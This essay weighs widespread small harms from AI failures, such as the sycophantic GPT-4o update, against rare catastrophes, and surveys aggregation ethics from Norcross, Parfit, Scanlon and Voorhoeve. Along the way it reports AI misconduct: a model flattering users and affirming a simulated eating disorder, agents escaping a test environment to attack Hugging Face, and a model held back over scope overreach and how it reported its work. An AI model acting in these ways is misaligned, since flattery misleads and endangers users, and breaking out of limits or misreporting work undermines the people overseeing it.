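# Weighing widespread small harms against rare catastrophes in early AI failures

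## Early AI failures and two kinds of harm

AI systems already fail often. Some failures do a little harm to a great many users, while others could do grave harm in one event. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, as OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In July 2026 AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) got out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Judging a developer's early record requires comparing failures as different as these. The comparison depends on whether small harms to different people can add up to something as bad as a disaster, and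 on whether people can undo the damage.

The fault in the GPT-4o update has a name, sycophancy: an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users without good reason.

### The argument for early release

The comparison matters because of iterative deployment, the policy of releasing AI systems in steps so that developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems how to make stronger ones safe. OpenAI has long defended this policy, arguing that nobody can foresee from theory alone how a new kind of system will go wrong. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans), observes that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far. In OpenAI's view, developers therefore have to learn from use in the world, and should do so early, while the stakes are "relatively low". Otherwise they will meet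 a very powerful system without practice and have only "one shot to get it right". Gradual release also gives governments and the public time to see what the technology does and write rules for it.

An OpenAI speaker told a Stanford audience that the company ships imperfect products, some of them embarrassing, and improves them through a tight feedback loop (STVP, *Is Developing AI Worth the Money*, 2024).

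All this assumes that lessons carry over from one system to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains how the company came to that assumption. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, so it treated existing systems with more caution than their power seemed to call for and initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees AGI as one point along a series of steadily more useful systems, so that studying each system is the way to make the next one safe. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ too much from their predecessors for this to be practical.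 OpenAI accepts part of this point, calling insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones.

The argument also assumes that the systems now failing are weak. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework (its policy on severe risks) and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned and argued in October 2026 that companies may be past that stage. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reported his call for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. He wrote that learning from systems after their release "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*), and that such failures do more damage as the systems grow stronger. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow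 down. Its earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, in which case OpenAI would significantly change its plans.

Even a weak system can do great damage if enough people use it. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a fault wasted one minute for each of them, to use a made-up figure, the total would be about 950 years, or roughly twelve lifetimes of eighty years. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether that loss is at all comparable to twelve deaths, but a developer who relies on weak systems doing only limited damage should have some answer to this. OpenAI's review of the episode concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, and noted how many people depend on a single system for guidance.

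An inequality helps to locate the dispute. Let $n$ be the number of people whom early failures touch and $h$ the average harm to each. Let $C$ be the harm of some later catastrophe, $p_0$ its probability if developers release nothing early, and $p_1$ its probability if they release early and learn from what happens. Leaving aside the ordinary benefits of the products, early release is worth its failures if

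$$n \times h < (p_0 - p_1) \times C$$

Defenders of iterative deployment point out that $h$ is small, but $n$ can be enormous, so the left side may still be large. A defender can answer that $C is larger still. This may well be true, but the defense then depends on the difference $p_0 - p_1$, that is, on whether developers learn anything about the catastrophe in question from early failures. Developers who correct a chatbot's flattery may learn a good deal about flattery but rather little about agents that break out of test environments. Early release might even raise the probability of catastrophe, and OpenAI itself listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. The left side also combines harms to different people into a single total, and some moral philosophers deny that this is always legitimate.

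### Diffuse harm and concentrated catastrophe

Diffuse harm is spread over very many people, most of whom suffer a small loss or face a small risk. A concentrated catastrophe is a single event, or a tightly linked chain of events, that gravely harms many people at once. The GPT-4o update did diffuse harm. The Hugging Face intrusion breached one company's systems. It was not a catastrophe, but it is relevant here because agents acting outside their developer's limits could cause one. The intrusion happened during a test, before any release, so withholding a model from the public does not by itself remove the danger.

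In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve "catastrophic" for harms that reach about a tenth of the world's population and still allow eventual recovery. An accident that killed a hundred thousand people in one city would be a concentrated catastrophe as defined above but fall far short of their threshold. They also reproduce a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that sorts risks by scope, from one person to all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Diffuse harms and catastrophes both have wide scope on this grid and mostly differ in severity. But the grid has no obvious place for a fault that is harmless to nearly everyone and crushing to a few. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could easily have such a fault, so diffuse harm needs to be divided further.

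In the simplest case, each person is certain to suffer a small loss. For example, an assistant that praises every draft gives each writer slightly worse advice than an honest one would. No individual has much to complain of, so any argument that the loss is serious has to rest on the number of people affected.

In other cases, which can also involve sycophancy, each person runs a small chance of a grave loss. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the GPT-4o update, relays a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Most people would never type such a request, but the reply might seriously harm someone who was really ill. OpenAI acknowledged that the update's behaviour raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. The risk to any one user is slight, but a few people may end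 up suffering as badly as the victims of a disaster. Someone who thinks that no number of wasted minutes could outweigh a death can still think that these scattered cases might, because some of them could be deaths.

A fault can also change conditions that everyone shares. Grey and Segerie describe epistemic erosion, in which AI-generated content makes it increasingly hard to tell truth from fiction. This damages shared goods, such as trust in recorded evidence, and affects people who have never used an AI system and cannot opt out. Adding up each person's loss may miss most of the harm, because a court or an election can work worse even if no citizen could say what they had lost. Blame is also harder to place, since according to Grey and Segerie such effects emerge from many actors and systems, and can do so without any of the actors intending them.

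These kinds of diffuse harm may need different moral treatment, but a single fault can cause all of them. A sycophantic chatbot gives many people worse advice and puts a few of them in danger. If enough people rely on it, it could also make the public as a whole more confident in mistaken beliefs. A single figure for the harm of sycophancy would not show which of these harms had been measured.

Comparisons of widespread small harms with catastrophes usually start from expected harm: the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over the possibilities. If a chatbot fault gives each of 500 million users a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the expected harm is 500 deaths. A one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that kills 50,000 people has the same expected harm. But if the risks to users are independent, the chatbot fault will almost certainly kill several hundred people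 in separate incidents, while the accident will most likely never happen.

Aggregation means adding harms to different people into a total. It raises few problems when both sides of the comparison involve deaths, as in that example. It is harder to weigh very many slight losses against a few deaths, because that requires deciding how many wasted minutes are equivalent to one life.

Recoverability is the degree to which people can stop, repair and learn from a harm after it has begun. A calculation of expected harm captures this only if it includes the future opportunities that the harm destroys. Nobody could use the lessons of the extreme case, an existential catastrophe, which Grey and Segerie describe as an event that would end humanity or permanently cut off its potential.

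### Three separate questions

People who compare early failures often treat three questions as one, even though the answers can differ: which failure is worse, which deserves more prevention effort, and which shows that continued release is safe.

Which failure is worse depends on how much harm it causes and how that harm is distributed. Deciding where to put prevention effort also requires knowing what the effort can achieve. OpenAI says it mitigates each risk according to its impact and how much it can affect that risk today. The second consideration can reverse a ranking by severity, because an easy fix for a mild fault may do more good than a difficult and uncertain attempt to prevent a disaster. But because some harms are irreversible, some researchers argue for prioritizing the prevention of unlikely, extreme events alongside work on present harms, as Grey and Segerie note.

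The amount of harm an AI system has caused so far can be poor evidence of whether its continued release is safe. A breach that did little harm may show that a developer cannot confine its agents, while a fault that irritated half a billion people may not. In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorization and on how it reported its work to the user. The stated reasons concerned the model's conduct, not the amount of harm to users.

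A run of small failures that developers noticed and fixed is also less reassuring than it may seem, because we would expect much the same record whether developers were learning what they need to know or a rare disaster with a quite different cause was still some years away.

So the objection from scale and the argument for iterative deployment partly address different questions. The objection is mainly about which failure is worse, while the argument depends on what early failures reveal about later systems. Someone could agree that sycophancy has done more total harm than any intrusion and still think the intrusion is the better reason to stop releasing models.

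Most of the disagreement is between four positions. Full aggregation is the view that harms to different people can always be added together, so enough small harms outweigh any large one. Limited aggregation, or partial aggregation, allows lesser harms to count together against a greater one only if they are close enough to it in size, so no number of wasted minutes can outweigh a death. The third position, which bears more directly on prevention and release, is that failures should be judged by their recoverability, with special weight given to those that people could not stop, repair or learn from. The fourth is that harm can be accumulative, growing through repetition and feedback until the total differs in kind from its parts, so a diffuse harm may be the early stage of a catastrophe.

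## The case for adding up small harms

Full aggregation implies that some number of headaches is worse than a death, which most people dislike on first hearing. Its defenders argue that anyone who rejects this conclusion must give up a belief that is even harder to abandon, and that most of us already act as if the conclusion were true.

### From a death to a headache

In *Comparing Harms*, Alastair Norcross (1997) imagined a vast number of people with minor headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. He argued that consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their outcomes, must accept that the killing is permissible for some finite number of headaches. Non-consequentialists can resist this conclusion, since they may think it wrong to kill an innocent person even when the outcome would be better. But comparing AI failures depends mainly on how bad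 the outcomes are, and Norcross's argument about the badness of outcomes does not involve killing.

Norcross starts with a claim that hardly anyone would deny, that a mildly sprained ankle is worse than one mild headache but not worse than mild headaches for billions of people. So enough headaches can outweigh a sprained ankle, and in the same way, enough sprained ankles can outweigh a broken ankle. He continues through worse and worse injuries until he reaches some kind of mutilation that, if enough people suffered it, would be worse than a single death.

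Read from the top down, this gives a chain. Let $x_1$ be a premature death and $x_m$ a mild headache, with a series of harms between them, each a little less bad than the one before. Write $\prec$ for "is less bad than". At each step more people suffer a slightly lesser harm, and the outcome is worse:

$$1 \cdot x_1 \prec n_2 \cdot x_2 \prec n_3 \cdot x_3 \prec \dots \prec n_m \cdot x_m$$

The conclusion then follows by transitivity, the principle that an outcome worse than a second one is also worse than anything the second is worse than. So $n_m$ headaches are worse than one death. Philosophers call this a spectrum argument.

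Anyone who wants to reject the argument but keep transitivity has to find a step that fails. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) tries to show how hard that is to accept. If boiling one person in 200-degree water is torture, then putting 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees is surely worse, and 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees is worse again. Eventually the water is only mildly unpleasant. Someone who thinks the sequence breaks has to believe that at some temperature, making the water imperceptibly cooler and putting a hundred times as many people in it does not make things worse.

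In *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea to its extreme by asking readers to choose between fifty years of torture for one person and a brief, barely noticeable dust speck in the eye for each of 3^^^3 people. That number is a tower of exponents, all threes, more than 7.6 trillion layers tall. Yudkowsky called the answer obvious without saying what it was. Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks the specks are worse, counts him among those who agree.

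With a number that large, nobody needs to work out exactly how bad a speck is, but a comment on the post, *How bad is the torture option?*, attempts an estimate. It assumes ten perceptions a second and treats a moment of torture as about half a million times worse than a speck. At that rate, fifty years would contain about 16 billion moments (the comment mistakenly says 1.5 billion), and the torture would equal roughly 8 quadrillion specks, or about a million for every person now alive.

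The estimate shows a limit of the spectrum argument, which establishes that some finite number of small harms outweighs a grave one but not what that number is. Suppose a chain has 24 steps and each step involves ten times as many people as the last. One death would then be as bad as $10^{24}$ headaches, more than a hundred trillion for every person alive. So someone could accept the whole argument and still deny that any real chatbot fault, affecting only half a billion users, comes close to being as bad as one death. To assess real failures, an aggregationist also needs an exchange rate between small and large harms.

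Bentham's Bulldog adds that we should not trust the contrary intuition, because people are bad at feeling the difference between large numbers. They will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. This is a good reason to doubt a gut feeling that no number of specks could matter, but it is not by itself a reason to think the specks are worse.

### Trades that people already make

Ordinary policy suggests how much serious harm people will accept in exchange for small benefits to many. Norcross's example is highway speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, and the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. Yet most people do not think the government is obliged to impose the lower limit. Norcross says the few who do should consider a limit of 40, then 30, and then the abolition of private cars. The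 Marginal Revolution blog post *Headaches* (2006) makes the same point about electricity, which few of us think we must give up even though some coal miners die horribly to supply it.

Norcross considers eight supposed differences between speed limits and the headache case and rejects them all. Several of these differences would also apply to AI developers. One is that nobody can say which road victims would have lived under a lower limit, but he thinks their anonymity is morally irrelevant. A governor who ordered the killing of the last survivors of a disaster would act no better by bombing the whole city to hide who they were.

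Another supposed difference is that road users benefit from fast roads and choose to take the risk. Norcross replies that some victims are children or pedestrians, and others never go near a car but breathe the exhaust. A developer who says that users chose the product faces a similar reply, since users may advise or harm people who did not choose it.

It might also matter that a government with high speed limits only lets people die, whereas the headache case involves killing someone. So Norcross describes a man carrying a headache cure who passes a drowning baby because stopping to help would make him miss his train. The man kills nobody, but most people find his choice just as hard to accept.

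Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, calls the analogy with speed limits dubious. One good reason to be wary of it is that a driver mostly trades her own minutes against her own small risk of death. She could find that trade reasonable and still think it monstrous to let a stranger die for other people's convenience.

Norcross (1998) later built an argument from small risks of this kind in *Great harms from small benefits grow*. He argued that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since on average five of them would die. He also argued that it is better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for 24 hours. By transitivity, one death is better than five million day-long headaches. This version gives a number, which is much smaller than Yudkowsky's. But it relies on treating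 a risk to many people as comparable with the certain death of one, which some philosophers dispute.

### Harms too small to feel

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it a mistake to doubt that anyone has been harmed when each user loses very little. He attacked the belief, quoted in Shrader-Frechette (1987), that an act cannot be wrong because of its effects if those effects are imperceptible.

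Parfit's best-known counterexample involves a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan 2021) restates the ordinary version, in which each torturer presses a button that gives his one victim a thousand electric shocks at once. Each shock is too faint to feel alone, but together they cause eight hours of agony. In the Harmless Torturers version, each torturer instead presses a button that gives one imperceptible shock to each of the thousand victims. Because all the torturers press their buttons, every victim still receives a thousand shocks and suffers the same agony, although no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

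Parfit thought that each Harmless Torturer acts just as wrongly as a torturer with one victim. His preferred explanation was that each adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people and so causes a great deal of suffering in total. For a time he also thought it useful to appeal to what the torturers do as a group, but in *What We Together Do* (1988) he withdrew this view and concluded that we never need to appeal to such joint effects.

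The example is good evidence that a harm can be real when nobody can feel it, but much weaker evidence that harms to different people add up, because every victim in it ends up in agony. McMahan illustrates this with a case he calls the Inflictors, in which a thousand people each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand victims, and no two Inflictors share a victim. A million people feel a faint pain, and nobody is in agony. McMahan thinks an Inflictor acts less wrongly than a Harmless Torturer who causes the same total pain, and that it would be hard to believe otherwise even if each Inflictor had five times as many victims.

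An aggregationist can question whether the totals are the same, since a thousand simultaneous pains in one body may be far more than a thousand times as bad as one. Still, an update that slightly harms each user once is closer to the case of the Inflictors than to that of the Harmless Torturers.

Parfit had a better argument for adding across people, which the blog post *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes. Suppose we should always give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. Now imagine a community of just over a million people, in which we face this choice once for each member. Always choosing the year gives everyone one extra year, while always choosing the minutes gives everyone about a million extra minutes, which is nearly two years. So a rule of always preferring the large benefit leaves everyone about a year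 worse off than always choosing the minutes.

A commenter named Doug objected that this shows the whole series of choices is wrong without showing that any one of them is. He said that taking fifty doses of a painkiller in fifty minutes would be bad for him, even though a single dose would not. The post's author replied that the doses interact, whereas the value of sparing Bob a year of pain does not depend on whether Jim was spared too. Doug agreed that the consequences are independent but thought an opponent of aggregation might still find a way to treat one choice differently from a million.

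The reply may not matter much for AI developers, because they do face such choices repeatedly with the same users. A company that always worked on the gravest harm to any individual, and never on faults that waste everyone's time, could leave all of its users worse off than one that sometimes fixed those faults first.

### A worked comparison

Parfit's argument suggests an exchange rate based on time. Health economists use one, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. A year in poor health counts for less than one QALY, so the scale covers both minor illness and early death.

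Take an invented case. An AI update costs each of 500 million users one hour of healthy life. A year has about 8,766 hours, so the total loss is

$$\frac{500{,}000{,}000 \times 1}{8{,}766} \approx 57{,}000 \text{ QALYs}$$

If each premature death means the loss of 40 QALYs, the update does as much harm as about 1,400 deaths. Suppose a different AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths, or 40,000 QALYs, so the update is about 1.4 times as harmful. But if the chance of the accident is 2 in 1,000, its expected harm is 2,000 deaths, which is more than the harm from the update.

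All the inputs are multiplied together, so it is easy to find the value of each input that would make the two failures tie if the others stayed the same.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the failures tie |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the update | 500 million | 351 million |
| Healthy life lost per user | 1 hour | 42 minutes |
| Chance of the accident | 1 in 1,000 | 1.43 in 1,000 |
| Deaths in the accident | 1 million | 1.43 million |
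| QALYs lost per death | 40 | 57 |

None of these margins is wide. A company knows roughly how many users it has, so an error in that number is unlikely to change the result. But an estimate of the chance of an accident that has never happened could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected harm from the accident would be seven times that from the update.

The loss per user is nearly as uncertain. People who spend an hour following bad advice usually don't lose the hour's full value, since they are still alive and may even enjoy it. If the real loss were one minute per user, users would lose about 950 QALYs from the update, equal to 24 deaths, and the accident would be about 42 times worse. So full aggregation does not establish in advance which kind of failure is worse, and two aggregationists who agreed about ethics could rank these failures in opposite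 orders because they disagreed about one probability.

### Is flattery a loss?

The calculation assumes that the update harms users, which is not obvious for a fault like sycophancy. Many people enjoy praise, and if well-being consists of pleasure, a flattering answer might leave its reader slightly better off.

The aggregationist can reply that if flattery harms none of half a billion users, the total harm is zero. But people can be harmed without noticing. A person who sends a weak job application because a chatbot praised it may never learn that an honest answer would have got her the interview. The losses are also likely to be uneven. If one user in a hundred loses a hundred hours and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is still one hour. The actual average is an empirical question that arguments about aggregation can't settle.

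Anyone who adds up small harms honestly must also subtract the benefits. If each user loses an hour to bad advice but gets 20 minutes' worth of pleasure from the praise, the net loss is 40 minutes per user. That is below the 42 minutes in the table, so the accident becomes the worse failure.

A flawed update should be compared with the same update without the flaw. If ChatGPT would help people write code equally well without flattering them, that help does not offset the harm of the flattery. It is relevant to a separate decision about whether to release the product at all. The accident should be assessed the same way, or the comparison will favor whichever product has more satisfied customers.

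Some critics would still object to subtracting harms from benefits. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits, because serious physical harms impair people's ability to pursue almost any aim. An aggregationist can accept this reason and count a serious injury as a very large loss. Keating rejects this approach because he bases the priority on autonomy rather than well-being. The aggregationist's remaining reply is that people do accept some serious injuries for the sake of fairly ordinary benefits, as they do with speed limits.

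### Thresholds

Schönherr's *Still Lives for Headaches* (2017) presents the spectrum argument as four premises taken from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. The premises are that headaches are bad, that harms to different people add up, that for every harm some lesser harm outweighs it if enough people suffer the lesser one, and that "worse than" is transitive.

Dorsey rejects the premise about lesser harms. He thinks a harm crosses a threshold when it interferes with someone's global plans, the major projects and relationships that characterize a life or a large part of it. Any harm above the threshold is worse than any number of harms below it. An hour of lost health rarely ruins anyone's global plans, so on this view the update would not be as bad as a death, however many users it had.

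The premise needs repair. The philosopher John Broome pointed out that a chain of ever smaller steps might approach a certain level of harm without ever passing it, and so never connect headaches with death. Schönherr therefore uses an explicit chain with a last member. It runs from premature death through serious migraines on seven days a week, then six, then five, down to a barely noticeable one-minute headache.

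If Dorsey is right, two neighbors somewhere in the chain must fall on opposite sides of his threshold, and Schönherr finds no such pair believable. He imagines Bob, whose life project is to play the trombone, but the noise gives him such bad headaches that he has to switch to the flute, his second choice. Bob's loss is above the threshold, so on Dorsey's view it would be worse than a month of serious migraines for a million people whose plans stayed intact, and Schönherr finds that absurd.

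If the threshold were moved to count only harms that wreck all of a person's possible projects, one person's ruin would outweigh everyone else on Earth losing all but one of their projects.

Thresholds also cause problems when harms are uncertain, like the accident in the example. Bentham's Bulldog presents an argument for this by the philosopher Michael Huemer. Suppose we can either spare everyone on Earth a stubbed toe or take an unimaginably small chance of saving one person from torture. Sparing the toes seems much better. But if we face the same choice in enough separate galaxies and spare the toes every time, somebody will almost certainly suffer torture that we could have prevented. If each choice was right, and events in other galaxies don't change whether it was right, then enough stubbed toes outweigh a torture.

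A defender of thresholds could deny that the choices combine in this way, or could insist on choosing the tiny reduction in the risk of disaster every time. A developer who did the latter would never fix an ordinary fault while any other action reduced that risk even slightly.

### Giving up transitivity

Some philosophers accept every step of the chain and still reject the conclusion. Rachels (1998) concedes that transitivity has great intuitive appeal but argues that it is false. One of his examples, quoted in Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, concerns a single person's experiences. The first outcome is one year of excruciating agony, the second is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, the third is 10,000 years of pain slightly milder still, and so on down to $10^{50}$ years of mild pain. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, yet the year of agony seems worse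 than the $10^{50}$ years of mild pain.

Larry Temkin, who has developed such examples with a similar aim, explains that this could happen because different considerations may matter in different comparisons. Neighboring pains are almost alike, so we compare them by how long they last. But agony and mild pain differ in kind, so duration may no longer matter.

Norcross replies that our intuitions about the far end of the sequence are worthless. In a version of Temkin's sequence that begins with two years of torture and doubles the duration at each step, the final hangnail lasts 32 million years. Two years is the same fraction of a life that long as 2.6 minutes is of an eighty-year life. If those 2.6 minutes of torture were spread out as ten seconds every five years, they would no longer seem so clearly worse than a permanent hangnail.

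*Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* offers a psychological explanation of the cycle. When two options are nearly the same in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide by the other. They may therefore neglect each small drop in pain, although the drops add up to an enormous one. If so, people's judgments about the steps of the chain could be among the unreliable ones. The spectrum argument relies on those judgments, so an aggregationist who uses this explanation takes some risk of undermining the argument.

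*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* gives a more formal reply, using sequences that mix good and bad experiences. Opponents of transitivity who accept every step in these sequences must conclude that something good is worse than something that is not good.

Giving up transitivity would also make decisions harder. Norcross imagines a runaway trolley whose driver can send it toward one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the broken legs, and the death worse than the headaches, then whatever the driver does, another option would have been better. A developer choosing among three faults could be in the same position.

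Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, thinks that abandoning transitivity would probably lead to skepticism about practical reasoning. He suggests that some options may be incommensurate in value, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. That avoids the cycle, but it might leave a developer unable to say whether the update or the accident was worse. The risk of skepticism is a reason not to deny transitivity just to avoid a conclusion about headaches, though it does not prove that transitivity is true.

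### Adding across people

The remaining premise is that harms to different people add up. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post rejects it by analogy with physics, arguing that a trillion low-frequency radio waves cannot displace an electron, though a single gamma ray can. The commenter also says that dust specks and torture activate different nerve fibers, so no number of specks could produce agony.

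An aggregationist can agree that nobody feels the sum of a million headaches. The argument for adding up harms requires only that each additional headache makes the outcome worse, by an amount that does not shrink to nothing as more people get headaches.

A deeper worry is that adding up harms treats people as mere containers of well-being, so that a gain to one person makes up for a loss to another. The utilitarian essay *Separateness of Persons* replies that even when a benefit to one person outweighs a harm to another, the harm is still regrettable for the sake of the person who suffered it.

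But a critic could agree that every headache is regrettable and still deny that any number of headaches should outweigh one person's need to be saved from death. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve takes this position and defends a form of limited aggregation.

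## The case that small harms cannot outweigh grave ones

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on the arm of a man named Jones and is giving him agonizing electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by taking the station off the air for fifteen minutes, and millions of people are watching a World Cup match. Most people think the rescuers should free Jones immediately, however many viewers there are. An aggregationist has to disagree, since with enough viewers their combined loss from missing the football would be worse than Jones's agony.

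Scanlon argues that we must be able to justify what we do to each person it affects, taken one at a time. If the rescuers waited, they would have to justify this to Jones, and the strongest objection any one viewer could make to rescuing him is that she would miss fifteen minutes of a match. Her objection is no stronger when millions of others share it. So we should compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and his is far stronger every time.

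In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) has since written that it may well have been a mistake to develop a specific moral theory from this idea, though he still calls the idea appealing. The case against adding up small harms does not depend on his theory. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar argues that ordinary beliefs about when we must help strangers can support the case just as well.

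### When the numbers matter

Comparing complaints one at a time can seem to rule out too much. An essay on the site Politika describes a sailor who can reach only one of two islands before the tide covers them. One person is stranded on the first island and two on the other. All three have the same complaint, so comparing them in pairs gives the sailor no reason to save the two rather than the one. John Taurek accepted this result in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He thought the numbers never count in themselves and recommended tossing a fair coin to give everyone an equal chance.

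Most opponents of aggregation want to save the two people rather than the one alone on an island. Steuwer's *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* gives a reason to do so that doesn't involve adding up claims, which is what philosophers in this debate call people's moral demands to be spared harm. The person alone has a claim to rescue, and an equal claim from one of the other two balances it. Nothing balances the third person's claim, so it decides whom to save. Similarly, we can tell which of two crowds is larger by pairing people off, without counting them.

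Numbers also seem to matter when the harms are unequal but fairly close. Always helping the person with the strongest claim would mean saving one person from death rather than a billion from paralysis, which Tomlin (2017) finds implausible in *On limited aggregation*. Scanlon did not go that far either, since he allowed lesser harms to count against a greater one if they are serious enough to be "relevant" to it.

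*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) develops this idea into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Voorhoeve observes that many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. The principle is meant to explain both judgments.

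### Voorhoeve's procedure

In practice the principle works as a procedure with four steps:

1. Measure the strength of each person's claim. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
2. For each claim, find the strongest claim that competes with it. Two claims compete if nobody could satisfy both.
3. Drop every claim that is too weak beside its strongest competitor.
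4. Add up the remaining claims on each side, weighted by their strength, and choose the side with the larger total.

Let $s_i$ be the strength of one person's claim and $s^*$ the strength of its strongest competitor. A simple way to write the third step is that the claim counts only if

$$s_i \geq r \times s^*$$

where $r$ is some fixed fraction. The number of people comes in only at the fourth step, after the weak claims have gone.

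Voorhoeve decides whether a claim is too weak to count against a stronger one by asking what the person would have to give up if the choice were hers. Lazar illustrates the test with Yolanda, who can either spare herself a headache or save the life of a stranger, Xavier. She would have to save Xavier, so her claim is irrelevant to his. But if she could save either her own legs or Xavier's life, she would be permitted to save her legs, so that claim is relevant. The test is based on what she must forgo for Xavier's sake, even though she might have no duty to inflict the same loss on herself.

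The test also explains why the number of headaches makes no difference. Yolanda may care more about herself than about a stranger, but even so she could not put her headache before his life. Steuwer asks how she could then complain if a third party, who has no special concern for her, does not put it first either. Everyone else with a headache is in the same position, so there are no complaints to add up. In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2017) later put the test in terms of sympathy, arguing that we should count a person's claim only if we could sympathize with her wish to put it before the strongest competing claim.

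The invented update described earlier takes an hour of healthy life from each of 500 million users. Under full aggregation, it was as bad as about 1,400 deaths. But a user who could save a stranger's life by giving up an hour would surely have to do it. Her claim to that hour therefore doesn't count against a death, and neither does any other user's. Their claims against the death would add up to zero even if there were 500 trillion users.

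| Choice | Always help the strongest claim | Voorhoeve's procedure | Full aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent one death or two deaths | Tie | Two deaths | Two deaths |
| Prevent one death or 1,000 lost arms | One death | Lost arms | Lost arms |
| Prevent one death or 500 million lost hours | One death | One death | Lost hours |

The middle row assumes that losing an arm is close enough to death to count, and that a thousand lost arms are worse in total than one death. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) makes the same assumptions for the sake of argument.

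On this view, how a harm is distributed matters as well as its size. Under full aggregation, the update is as bad as 1,400 deaths. Under Voorhoeve's procedure, those deaths would count in full against any other deaths, but the lost hours spread across users would not count at all against even one death. A developer who knows only the average loss per user therefore cannot apply the procedure.

Steuwer finds serious faults in simpler ways to stop headaches from outweighing a life. One is to treat death as infinitely bad, but then two deaths would be no worse than one, and no number of slightly lesser harms could outweigh a single death. Another is to cap the total badness of each kind of harm. But once enough people faced a severe disability, the total would be so near the cap that we should cure someone's headache rather than save one more person from the disability.

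### The chain from death to headaches

Limited aggregationists can accept every step of the spectrum argument and still reject its conclusion. Kowalczyk describes three islands whose people need the same medicine. Without it, the only person on the first island will die, a thousand people on the second will each lose an arm, and a million on the third will each lose a finger. Suppose losing an arm is serious enough to count against a death, and losing a finger is serious enough to count against losing an arm but not against a death. A ship's crew that can help only one of two islands should then save the arms over the life and the fingers over the arms, but the life over the fingers.

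These verdicts form a cycle, which looks like the failure of transitivity that caused problems for Rachels and Temkin. Tomlin thinks it is less serious here, because Temkin's view is about which outcomes are worse, while Voorhoeve's and Scanlon's views are about whom we ought to help, which can depend on the options we have. A follower of Voorhoeve could concede that the faulty update is worse than one death and still insist that we ought to prevent the death.

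However, an option the captain would not choose can still affect which of the others she should choose. If the ship can reach any of the three islands, the presence of the dying person rules out saving the fingers, and the captain should save the arms. If she then learns that she cannot reach the dying person, she should save the fingers instead, although she was never going to that person's island. Voorhoeve and the philosopher Frances Kamm defend this by arguing that it would be disrespectful to let someone die for the sake of other people's fingers, but not to let her die in order to save many people's arms. Tomlin, who is otherwise a severe critic of the view, finds this defense convincing.

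### Small losses that fall on one person

Voorhoeve's procedure restricts adding up losses across people but allows it within a single life. As Tomlin notes, a minor ailment may be irrelevant when weighed against a death, even though a lifetime of untreated minor ailments is relevant. He suggests applying the view to a whole policy or series of decisions in such cases. A company that assessed each update to its chatbot separately might find every loss too small to count and miss the updates' combined harm to a regular user.

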